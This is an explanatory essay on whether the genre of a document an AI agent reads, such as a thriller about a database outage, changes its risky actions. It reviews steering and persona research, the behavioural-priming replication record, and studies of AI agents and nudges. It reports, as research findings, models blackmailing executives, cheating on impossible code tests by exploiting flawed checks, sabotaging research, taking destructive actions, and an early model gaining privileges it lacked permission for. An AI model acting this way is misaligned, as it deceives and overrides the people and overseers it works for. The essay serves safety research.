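Personality traits can have directions too. Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a written description of the trait is enough to start the procedure. The vector is the difference between the averages of two groups of replies. Developers can use it to monitor a model or to suppress the trait.

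*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarises this work and reports that system prompts and examples of a trait also move a model along that trait's persona vector. So text in the context window can change how strongly a model represents a trait that affects its behaviour. But a page about someone else's outage is a much weaker cue than a system prompt that tells the model how to act or examples that display the trait itself.

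Steering proves that a direction can change behaviour. It does not prove that an ordinary document moves the model far enough along that direction to matter. As a rough approximation:

> effect of reading = distance the document moves the model × change in behaviour per unit of distance

Steering experiments estimate the second quantity and leave the first unknown.

Steering a model in any direction may also disturb it. Anthropic checked for this in the system card, or published safety report, for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers steered an early version away from directions for recognising a test, then compared the results with steering along random directions taken from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Random steering had small or no clear effects on misbehaviour. The researchers kept all steering to about a tenth of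 the size of the model's typical activations, because stronger steering began to produce odd outputs.

### A direction for taking risks

If a model's activations contain a direction for willingness to take risks, reading a document could move the model along it. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) looked for such a direction in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. The model made 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, a new gamble replaced the rejected one, and the researchers used the sequence of choices to infer which kinds of gamble the model favoured. They then recorded the model's activations as it judged the appeal of each gamble, and fitted the direction that best predicted its preferences.

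Steering along this direction changed the model's choices in four other gambles, such as choosing between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. It also changed how the model described real-life acts and how risky it rated them. When steered towards risk, the model called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense".

Zhu and colleagues made a simpler direction by subtracting the activations for words such as "safety" and "caution" from those for words such as "danger" and "gamble", and it had little effect on choices. This is the most useful result for the study of genre, because a thriller is full of words about danger and might strongly activate the model's representation of danger as a subject without changing its willingness to take a risk.

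The word-based direction did affect the ratings of how risky an act is. When used to push the model towards caution, it changed those ratings more than a direction based on the prices the model would pay for gambles did. How dangerous an act seems to the model may therefore be partly separate from how willing it is to accept danger, as Zheng's experiment with pictures and stocks also suggested.

It is hard to infer from the size of these effects how much reading would change a model's choices. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each direction by its effect on the same four gambles, which probably inflates the results. Their strongest intervention shifted the model by 900 times the length of the direction, and they did not compare this with the shift that ordinary text produces.

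### The Assistant Axis

A model trained as an assistant can still play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, were from their default character. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, it answered 240 questions under each of five descriptions of the character, giving 1,200 replies. The researchers averaged the activations across the roles that the model played fully, and subtracted this average from the average for its default replies.

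The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators lie near the default assistant, while ghosts, bards and hermits lie far from it. The axis describes how the model itself is writing, not what it is reading, so reading a thriller may not move the model toward the far end, even though the traits there include "dramatic" and "subversive" in Qwen. In Gemma, "engineer" is among the roles most like the assistant, so an agent that took on the character of the engineer in the thriller might barely move along the axis.

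Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt a role completely. When Qwen was playing a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Activation capping, a gentler intervention, is better evidence about ordinary variation than steering, which can push a model into states it would never reach by itself. Capping acts only when the model's activations fall below a typical value on the axis, and it moves them back up to that value. On prompts that told models to play harmful characters, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. However, the activations in this test drifted because the models were told to play a role.

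#### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues also looked for drift in conversations where nobody assigned a role. Other models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

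Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical advice kept the models in their default character. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

The researchers then embedded 15,000 user messages and used the embeddings to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation. This suggests that a bounded task, such as freeing disk space, could return a model to its default character after it has read something odd.

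The analysis can't show whether the model's position depends on the latest message or on a state that lasts for the whole conversation. Each conversation had one subject, so a message about grief usually followed other messages about grief. The latest message would therefore predict the model's position well even if the first one had set it. The latest messages explained only about 10% of the change in position from one reply to the next, but this is consistent with both explanations, because a conversation on one subject leaves little systematic change to explain. Conversations that switch suddenly from grief to coding would distinguish between them.

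The order of events also differs in the outage example, where the latest user message is the bounded task but the latest text is the thriller. If user messages influence the agent most, it should stay close to its default character. If the latest text does, the tool call right after the thriller is the riskiest, and a few dry server results should return the agent to its default character.

#### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

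Models gave more harmful replies when they were further from the assistant end of the axis. In the test, a model answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. Its position on the axis during the first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it complied with the harmful request. Squared, these correlations mean that position accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmfulness.

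The harmfulness of the replies depended on the character as well as its distance from the assistant. Angels and demons were about equally far away, but models playing demons gave more harmful replies. The role-play instruction was also still in the context window when the harmful request arrived, so the correlation doesn't show that a drifted state persists after its cause is gone. It would have to persist for a thriller to affect later routine work.

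### Emotion directions taken from stories

Emotions give a more direct link to genre, because researchers use fiction to find the directions in a model's activations that represent emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

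The resulting vectors respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. The vector for "terrified" was more active when a user cheerfully reported taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000 mg, although only one digit had changed. Reading a thriller would almost certainly activate some of these vectors.

The vectors mainly represent the emotion most relevant to the current text or to the words about to follow, so the story wouldn't necessarily put the model into a lasting mood. Across eight test prompts, the emotional content of a reply correlated more strongly with the vectors' values immediately before the reply (0.87) than with their values at the end of the user's message (0.59). A model can therefore represent someone's panic while preparing a calm response.

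Some of the earlier tone carries over. In one test, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either well or badly, and then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's early layers, the difference between the two versions largely disappeared once the wording was the same. In the late layers, it persisted through the description of the party and was large just before the reply. But the state of the marriage was relevant to giving good advice. A thriller would have a similar effect only if the late layers also carried forward a tone that had no bearing on the task.

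#### What happens when researchers steer emotions

Emotion vectors can change a model's simple choices. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model as it read 32 of 64 possible activities, then asked it to choose between pairs. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points, enough to raise a 50% chance of being chosen to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points, enough to reduce a 50% chance to about 15%. The added vectors were half the size of the model's typical activations, so we can't infer from these results what an ordinary page would do.

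The same vectors also affected serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering in company-email scenarios like the one Hryszko used. In another scenario, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, but could cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests.

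*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses a third set of results, which comes from the Claude Mythos Preview system card and concerns destructive actions by agents. The table shows the direction of each effect.

| Push | Behaviour | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | Blackmail | Increase |
| More "calm" | Blackmail | Decrease |
| Less "nervous" | Blackmail | Increase |
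| More "desperate" | Cheating on code tests | Increase |
| More "calm" | Cheating on code tests | Decrease |
| More positive emotion | Destructive actions | Increase |
| More negative emotion | Destructive actions | Decrease |

Anger had a less consistent effect. A moderate push toward anger increased blackmail, but a strong one led the model to expose the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. So an effect measured at one strength may not hold at another.

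A thriller usually contains both desperation and nervousness, which have opposite predicted effects in the table. Of the three behaviours, destructive actions are the closest to deleting a database table without permission, and the results for them suggest that a frightening page should make an agent more careful and a cheerful one less careful. An enthusiastic thread preceded the unauthorised installation in the university lab, although the agent there had several other reasons to act.

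Excitement also appears in an incident Anthropic describes, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. As the model planned this, a tool that translates activations into words produced descriptions of escalating excitement. This is only a correlation. The excitement could have encouraged the rule-breaking, but it could just as easily have come from finding a clever solution.

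Because the vectors are local in scope, the end of a page, which comes closest to the next tool call, should affect the agent more than the middle. The invented thriller ends with the service coming back, while the confession ends with the engineer still thinking about what she did. An agent might therefore delete the table more often after the thriller, even though both narrators are afraid.

Someone who checked an agent's notes for signs of agitation after it read a thriller could miss a change of this kind. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased the "desperate" vector, it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

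#### Emotions or situations?

Peiris doubts that emotions drive these results. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector for desperation may instead represent a situation in which an agent is running out of options. In the destructive-action tests, steering towards "paranoia" and towards "perfectionist" had the same effect, although one is an emotional state and the other a personality trait. That makes sense if both vectors represent a situation that calls for care.

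Peiris also expects a model driven by desperation to sound desperate, and so takes the model's composure while cheating as evidence against the emotional account. This argument is less convincing, because a vector could affect which action the model takes without affecting its choice of words.

The two accounts make different predictions about genre. If emotion drives behaviour, rewriting an incident report as a thriller could change an agent's actions even when every fact stays the same. The rewrite should matter less if the situation drives behaviour, because the disk is full and the writes are failing in all three versions. Peiris proposes comparing emotion vectors with other internal measurements on the same episodes. This would help show which account is right, but it would not measure the effect of reading.

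### What a thriller implies about the assistant

The persona selection model is a broader theory of why language models act as they do. A model is first trained to predict human writing, which teaches it to simulate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that an AI assistant's behaviour depends largely on what the model has learned about this character.

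The theory explains why a model trained to insert security flaws into code without telling the user can become hostile in unrelated conversations, because a person who secretly inserts flaws is more likely to be malicious. The same training doesn't have this effect if the user asks for the flaws, since the code is then only evidence of following instructions.

By this reasoning, a thriller should have little effect on the agent in the outage. The story shows what an engineer did under pressure, which is almost no evidence about the character of the agent that found it on a wiki. Examples of the agent's own past behaviour should matter more. This fits the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which agents that read records of their own completed tasks carried out more harmful requests.

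Marks and colleagues also consider whether a model might simulate a whole story in which the Assistant is one character, which would make genre more important. The plot could require a helpful assistant to become corrupted, as the teacher does in *Breaking Bad*. They call this "narrative agency" and leave open whether it exists. If it does, a thriller would be most dangerous when the agent's own job resembles the story's next scene. A story about a full disk would then be more dangerous than an equally tense story about a bank robbery, because the agent also has a full disk.

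### Training on stories and reading them

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that older Claude models in the blackmail test may have taken the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

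The result with the names suggests that the model had become detached from its trained character, but it doesn't show that drama was the cause. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same emails as dull office notes without changing any of the facts. If the model then blackmailed less often, that would be good evidence that genre affects its behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues instead changed what the model had learned about AIs by training it on 14 million tokens of fiction in which AIs behave well. It then made fewer harmful choices in their tests, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from training on the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns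 from scores on its behaviour.

These results concern training on stories, so they aren't evidence about the effect of reading one during a task. Training changes the model's parameters and so affects every later conversation, whereas reading changes only the activations, and its influence ends when the text and everything the agent wrote in response to it have left the context window. Training also involves far more text. One training set contained about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens, or 2,500 tokens per story on average, while an agent might read a single thriller.

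The training experiments did not isolate genre either. They compared models trained with and without the stories, which showed AIs making good decisions and explained why. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail in the stories mattered, or whether any fiction about kind AIs would have worked.

### How long could an effect last?

The emotion vectors are local, but the model can still draw on the thriller in its context window, which is how Sofroniew and colleagues think models keep track of characters' emotions. An effect could therefore disappear during routine work and return when the agent finds something that resembles the story, such as a table called session_archive after it has read about session_log.

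Some changes in a model's manner do last in long coding sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, with the agents Claude Code and Codex. At several points in a session, they copied it, asked the copy an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the original. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but after a long session pick Python and praise its quick feedback.

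The researchers tested 23 models on one session and on meaningless text of the same length. Another model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answers matched an assistant's usual manner. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after the meaningless text. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily as the session continued.

Lu and colleagues found that coding causes little drift, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different things. Lu's team tracked activations in simulated chats of up to 15 turns. Ding and colleagues scored how models talked about themselves after real sessions, the longest of which had more than 9,000 steps. A model that says it likes Python is not necessarily more willing to take a risky action such as deleting a database table. When models continued the same task,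 the earlier session improved their tool calls, probably because it contained useful information.

The session's particular content may not have mattered much, because unrelated sessions, and real ones in shuffled order, changed the models' manner by a similar amount. The comparison text was meaningless, so almost any long stretch of real work might have this effect. One page in an unusual style is a much smaller change than a long stretch of work.

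Summarising the session when the context window filled up did not reliably restore the model's usual manner. A plainly worded summary of a thriller might therefore preserve more of the thriller's influence than a reader would expect, although the summary here covered a whole working session.

One short exchange inserted before the question restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. It reminded the model of its role and showed it the kind of answer to give, but control exchanges suggest that other interruptions might also work. This somewhat supports the idea that the latest message strongly influences the model. But an agent clearing a disk may make dozens of tool calls without a new message from its user, so nothing would interrupt the influence of a page it had read early on.

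## What happened to behavioural priming in people

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for decades. Behavioural priming is the claimed effect of incidental words or images on a person's later, seemingly unrelated behaviour. In the 1990s and 2000s, experimenters reported many such effects, some large. When other teams repeated several of the most famous experiments with more people and stricter controls, they found little or no effect.

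Nobody seriously disputes a simpler kind of priming, in which people recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse". This effect has been known since 1971 (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, *Registered Replication Report*, 2018). A language model does something similar by design, since "nurse" in its context window makes "doctor" a more likely next word. Behavioural priming needs more steps, because a word must bring an idea to mind and the idea must then change an action that the person doesn't connect with the word. For the agent with the full disk, the equivalent would be a tense story leading it to run a delete command.

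### Old-age words and walking speed

The most famous experiment measured how fast students walked. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) had 30 students at New York University make four-word sentences from sets of five jumbled words, supposedly as a language test. Some students got words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "retired", but none about slowness. The others got neutral words. As each student left, an accomplice pretending to wait for a professor timed the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor with a hidden stopwatch.

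Students took 8.28 seconds on average after the old-age words and 7.30 seconds after the neutral ones. Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 new students and got 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. If the groups were equal in size, Cohen's d was about 1.0 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. These are very large effects for a few words in a language test. In a separate check, only one of 19 students noticed any connection between the words and old age.

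In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels and timed them with infrared sensors. The students took 6.27 seconds after the old-age words and 6.39 seconds after the neutral ones, so the old-age words did not slow them down. *Automaticity of social behavior*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication, by Pashler and colleagues in 2011.

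Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the people running the experiment could have caused the original result. They recruited ten experimenters to test five students each. In an hour-long briefing, half of the experimenters were told that old-age words make people walk more slowly, and the other half were told the opposite. The first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who behaved as that experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters could see which words each student had received, and they used a stopwatch because they believed the sensors were unreliable. The table gives the average times in seconds.

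| What the experimenter expected | Sensors: old-age words | Sensors: neutral words | Stopwatch: old-age words | Stopwatch: neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | 6.95 | 6.52 | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | 6.07 | 6.01 | 5.80 | 6.43 |

Sensor timings showed that the old-age words slowed students by 0.43 seconds when the experimenter expected them to walk slowly, but by only 0.06 seconds when the experimenter expected them to walk fast. Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words work only when the experimenter's behaviour supports them. That may be right, but the experiment was small, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the difference between the two slowdowns could be due to chance.

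The experimenters' expectations had a clearer effect. Averaged over both sets of words, students took 6.75 seconds with experimenters who expected them to walk slowly and 6.04 seconds with those who expected them to walk fast. This gap is larger than the gap between old-age and neutral words in either group. Experimenters who expected speed also made stopwatch errors, recording times that were too short after old-age words and too long after neutral ones. These errors created a difference of 0.63 seconds where the sensors measured almost none.

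It is uncertain how much of this applies to the 1996 experiment. The accomplice with the stopwatch did not know which words a student had seen. The experimenter who handed out the test picked prepared packets at random so that he would not know either. Doyen and colleagues write that the original paper describes no such precaution for him, but it does. They also found that a glance at the test was enough to reveal the condition, so the precaution may not have worked.

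### Professors and football hooligans

In 1998, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that thinking about professors made people better at trivia. Students primed with intelligence, for example by imagining life as a professor, answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.5% for students primed with stupidity, for example by imagining life as a football hooligan. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 800 times.

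O'Donnell and colleagues organised a replication in 40 laboratories and developed the procedure with Dijksterhuis, so critics could not easily dismiss the replication as a poor copy of the original. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions that were supposedly for a different student's project. A computer assigned the roles, so the experimenters did not know who had which. Each laboratory fixed its sample size in advance, and a team member wrote the analysis programs using simulated data before anyone collected real data.

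Twenty-three laboratories met the requirement to test at least 25 men and 25 women in each condition. Their 4,493 students scored an average of 0.14 percentage points higher after writing as a professor than after writing as a hooligan, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 1.00. That is about one extra correct answer for every 24 students. Only two of the 23 laboratories found a difference clearly different from zero, and in both, the students who wrote as hooligans did better.

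One result leaves a slight possibility of an effect. When O'Donnell and colleagues excluded every student who suspected a link between the two tasks or an effect on their score, the "professors" among the remaining third did 2.3 points better. With all 40 laboratories included, the advantage fell to 1.2 points, and the confidence interval included zero. The students also answered the questions about suspicion after the trivia test, so their performance may have affected their answers.

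### Does literary fiction make people better at reading minds?

The walking and trivia experiments used lists of words and short writing tasks. *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013) varied genre itself, which makes it the closest human parallel to an agent reading a thriller. Its five experiments compared people who read a short piece of literary fiction with people who read nonfiction, popular fiction or nothing. Everyone then took tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. In the best-known test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for the emotion in each. Readers of literary fiction scored higher.

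According to The New School, the New York university where Kidd and Castano worked, the literary texts came from recent prize winners and finalists. The popular fiction came from Amazon bestsellers and an anthology, and the nonfiction from *Smithsonian Magazine*. These texts tell different stories about different people, so any difference in scores could come from their content rather than their genre. Their lengths also differ. In the fifth experiment, the three literary texts averaged about 4,700 words and the three popular ones about 6,800. With so few texts per genre, one unusual story could change the result.

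The statistical evidence was also weaker than one would expect from five successful experiments. CultureCase (2014), a digest of research on the arts, reports that the second experiment had 114 people, divided among three conditions, and the fifth had 356. *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* (van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018) lists test results for the four comparisons between literary and popular fiction, which correspond to p-values of about 0.058, 0.048, 0.040 and 0.014. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

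A real effect, tested with enough people, should produce mostly very small p-values, but two of these four are just under the significance threshold and one is just over it. Van Kuijk and colleagues checked this formally with a p-curve analysis and concluded that the evidence was inadequate or absent. The estimated effect is also smaller in the largest experiment, with a d of about 0.3, compared with roughly 0.5 in the three smaller ones.

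Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. Van Kuijk and colleagues recruited 558 people to repeat the fifth experiment and kept 393 after applying Kidd and Castano's exclusion rules. Their results largely agreed with the original. But in an earlier published analysis of the same data, they had used different exclusion rules and found that genre made no difference. The conclusion therefore depended on the rules for excluding participants, including how fast someone could turn the pages and still count as having read the story.

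According to OnFiction (2016), a blog about the psychology of fiction, Maria Panero and colleagues combined three separate replication attempts and found no effect. Kidd and Castano objected that the team had not properly randomized who read which text, and had kept participants who didn't read the texts or didn't take a test of how many authors they knew. In a published reply, Panero's team points out that Kidd and Castano's own reanalysis of the data did not reproduce the original pattern either.

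Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) also included the literary fiction experiment when they repeated 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large on average. They found a significant effect in the same direction as the original in 13 of the 21 studies, but not in the literary fiction experiment. Van Kuijk and colleagues pooled the original results with the published direct replications available to them and found a small average effect that was not significant.

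Even a reliable improvement would have had limited relevance to risky actions. A story about complex characters might exercise the skill of recognising emotions in photographs, but a decision to delete a table depends on willingness as well as skill.

### Media that glorify risk

Research on risk-taking comes closer to that decision. *The Effects of Risk-Glorifying Media Exposure on Risk-Positive Cognitions, Emotions, and Behaviors* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 80,000 people. The media included video games, films, advertisements and music that make activities such as reckless driving or heavy drinking look attractive. People exposed to more of this material tended to be more inclined to take risks. The average effect was 0.41, on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d.

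In the correlational studies, researchers only observed what people watched or played and what risks they took. People who like danger probably choose more films and games about it, which would produce a correlation even if the media had no effect. The experiments avoid this problem but are open to the same biases as the other research in this field.

The association was stronger when the media matched the measured risk, for example when people played a racing game and then faced a choice about dangerous driving. This suggests that what a text depicts may matter more than its genre. The media in these studies had a message as well as a style, because they showed risk as attractive. A thriller could convey the opposite message, for example by having the deletion destroy the company.

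### How small studies produce large effects

In an experiment with 15 people in each of two groups, about the size of the walking study, the two averages must differ by about 0.75 standard deviations, a large difference, to reach a p-value below 0.05. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would produce a significant result only about 8% of the time, and the estimate would then be nearly four times too large or have the wrong sign.

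If journals publish mainly significant results, readers see the lucky experiments and not the others. This is called **publication bias**. Suppose 100 teams run the experiment with 15 people per group and about eight get a significant result. Those eight or so are published and agree on a large effect, while the other 92 or so go unpublished. This can happen without any dishonesty, and each published study may report its own data accurately.

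Flexible analysis adds to the problem. The experiment by van Kuijk and colleagues had five measures of theory of mind. If the measures were independent and reading had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one would still be significant is

> 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

A researcher who could report whichever measure gave a significant result would have a 23% chance of a false positive, instead of the intended 5%. The chance rises further if the researcher can also choose whom to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which background factors to adjust for. Researchers can have good reasons for each choice and still be drawn towards the options that produce a result.

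It can be hard to tell whether an analysis chosen after seeing the data is reasonable or just convenient. In another of their experiments, Bargh and colleagues measured how long students waited before interrupting a conversation. Students interrupted sooner after unscrambling words about rudeness. But 21 of the 34 students never interrupted within the ten-minute limit, so the average times meant little, and the researchers compared the percentages who interrupted instead. The switch was sensible, and they reported both analyses. If only one analysis had shown an effect and they had reported only that one, readers could not have known about the other.

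### Positive averages and large replications

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies and so should average out the luck of any single one, have found positive effects of behavioural priming. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 352 effects of incidental words on behaviour and found an average d of about 0.35. *Priming Behavior* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) found an average d of 0.37 across 862 effects. Both teams corrected for publication bias and concluded that it did not explain the average effect.

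These numbers are hard to reconcile with the result from the 23 laboratories. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) studied such conflicts by comparing meta-analyses with large preregistered replications by several laboratories for 15 psychological effects. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the effects. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications.

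If the same ratio held for priming, an average of 0.35 would correspond to a true effect of about 0.12. Detecting an effect that small four times in five would take roughly 1,100 people per group. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the 15 effects came from many areas of psychology, and meta-analyses of priming combine many different experiments. Some kinds of priming may work well and others not at all.

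Professor priming shows how corrections for bias can fail. O'Donnell and colleagues mention an earlier p-curve analysis of 16 published studies, which indicated that the studies contained real evidence of the effect. A separate series of nine experiments had already failed to find the effect, and the 23 laboratories then found almost exactly zero. A correction depends on assumptions about how unsuccessful results went missing, and it may not detect results that researchers improved by choosing among analyses. When they conflict, a large study with a plan fixed in advance deserves more weight than an average of small studies without one.

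In a **registered report**, the journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, so neither the researchers nor the journal can select for positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

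A success rate of 96% is implausibly high. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, only 80% would succeed. Bias does not explain the whole gap between 96% and 44%, though, because researchers often use registered reports to recheck findings they already doubt, and those tests should fail more often.

### The defence: hidden conditions

Defenders of priming reply that a failed replication may have lacked a condition the effect needs. *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science* (Joseph Cesario, 2014) argues that the effect of a word should depend on the person and the situation, so psychologists should not expect it to appear everywhere. Someone who likes elderly people and someone who dislikes them may react differently to the same words. Because theories of priming do not yet specify these conditions, called moderators, Cesario considers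 failures by other laboratories hard to interpret. He therefore asks researchers who report a priming effect to replicate it themselves first.

The argument is reasonable in principle, and the experimenters' expectations in Brussels could be one such condition. But it makes a positive result as hard to interpret as a negative one. If nobody can predict when an effect will appear, a successful experiment with 30 students in New York is a poor guide to what 30 students elsewhere will do.

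The professor replication also tested whether the effect depended on several proposed conditions. In two unpublished replications, Dijksterhuis and colleagues had found the effect in men but not in women. O'Donnell and colleagues found a difference of 0.01 percentage points in men and 0.02 in women. It also mattered little whether students were tested alone or in groups, or whether they had heard of football hooligans.

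If hidden conditions make an effect strong in some settings and absent in others, results from different laboratories should vary more than chance would produce. Results from the 23 laboratories, in 13 countries, did not clearly do so. Results from all 40 varied slightly more than expected, so there may be small differences between settings, but they varied far too little to hide a typical effect of 13 points.

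### Are agents more easily swayed than people?

These failures do not set an upper limit on how strongly a text can affect a language model. A thriller that an agent has read is normally still in its context window when it acts, whereas a student walking down a corridor no longer has the word list in front of her and can see, hear and remember many other things. The lesson about method still applies, because a researcher can also run an agent experiment with a few convenient texts and report only the measure that worked.

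Two studies led by Manuel Cherep at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directly compare how agents and people respond to nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by marking one as the default.

In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), people and 14 models played a game in which they spent points to uncover prizes hidden in baskets and then picked a basket. Dolan (2026) reports some of the models' results in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. When the game offered one basket as the default, people took it about 88% of the time and several models took it 99 to 100% of the time. In another version, one type of prize took fewer points to uncover. When this steered players towards less useful information, people followed it 57% of the time and most models followed it 83 to 100% of the time.

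Following a nudge can be a good choice. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports how much the players earned. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually a good choice and saved the points players would have spent on looking. With the default on offer, GPT-4o and three other models each earned about 179.5 points per game, compared with 175 for people. The models' readiness to accept the default did not reduce their earnings in that part of the game.

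At the start of some games, a message recommended a basket picked at random. People chose that basket 37% of the time, while the eight models chose it 62% to 99% of the time and earned less than people did. But when the recommendation came after the player had already chosen, two models followed it less often than people did.

In the second study, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 agents and 30 people chose between pairs of products in a realistic online shop. The software added a line under one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that it was a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The paper reports that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension measured, but its table gives a more mixed picture.

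In the condition that people also completed, the added line made them 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect was larger for eight of the agents and smaller for the other nine. It averaged about 15 points across the agents, ranging from −4 for GPT-4o Mini to 37 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the two products had the same price and rating, the effect rose to 53 points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o, but no people took part in that condition.

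Much of the overall gap between agents and people came from customer ratings. A higher rating raised the chance of selection by 5 points for people and by as much as 81 points for agents, in the case of o4 Mini. Choosing the better-rated product is sensible when shopping for someone who has stated no preferences, so a strong response to ratings may not be a weakness. A preference for whichever product comes first is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it saw first, compared with 4 points for people.

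When the user's instructions included a distrust of expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations on the agents almost disappeared. More reasoning has weakened nudges less reliably. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents using a shop's graphical interface chose a preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a lot of it, compared with 50% when nothing was preselected. Reasoning appeared to strengthen the other kind of nudge, which relied on social influence.

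Nudges are only partly comparable to priming, because a default or a "best seller" label is part of the choice itself and often carries information about which option is better. The old-age words had nothing to do with walking to a lift. People respond to defaults quite reliably, as the 88% in the basket game shows, but they did not reliably slow down after reading about Florida and bingo. A model could likewise be very sensitive to a label on an option and barely respond to the style of a page it read earlier. Consistent with this, the steering direction that Zhu and colleagues built from words about danger had little effect on a model's gambles.

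## How to test whether genre changes risky actions

No experiment described so far gave agents the same facts in different genres and then counted risky actions. The outage task is a good basis for such an experiment. An agent can repeat a task thousands of times from the same starting point, so an experimenter can avoid the small samples that misled priming researchers.

### Writing and checking the documents

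The test starts with fact sheets that each describe an invented outage, including what failed and when, what the engineer deleted, and how the outage ended. Each sheet is rewritten in every genre under study, such as a thriller, a first-person confession, a forum post and an incident report. One writer produces all the versions of a sheet, and different writers take different sheets. Otherwise, one writer's habits could be mistaken for features of a genre.

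A neutral control text tells the same story in plain prose of the same length, with no drama, narrator or log format. Matching the length is awkward because a thriller uses words to build suspense, and the control has to replace them with something else. Routine details such as a ticket number can fill the space, as long as they are irrelevant to the deletion and appear in every version.

The test also includes a no-document condition, in which the agent's search finds nothing. The difference between this condition and the neutral text is the effect of reading any page about a deleted table. The thriller's style accounts for any further difference between the neutral text and the thriller.

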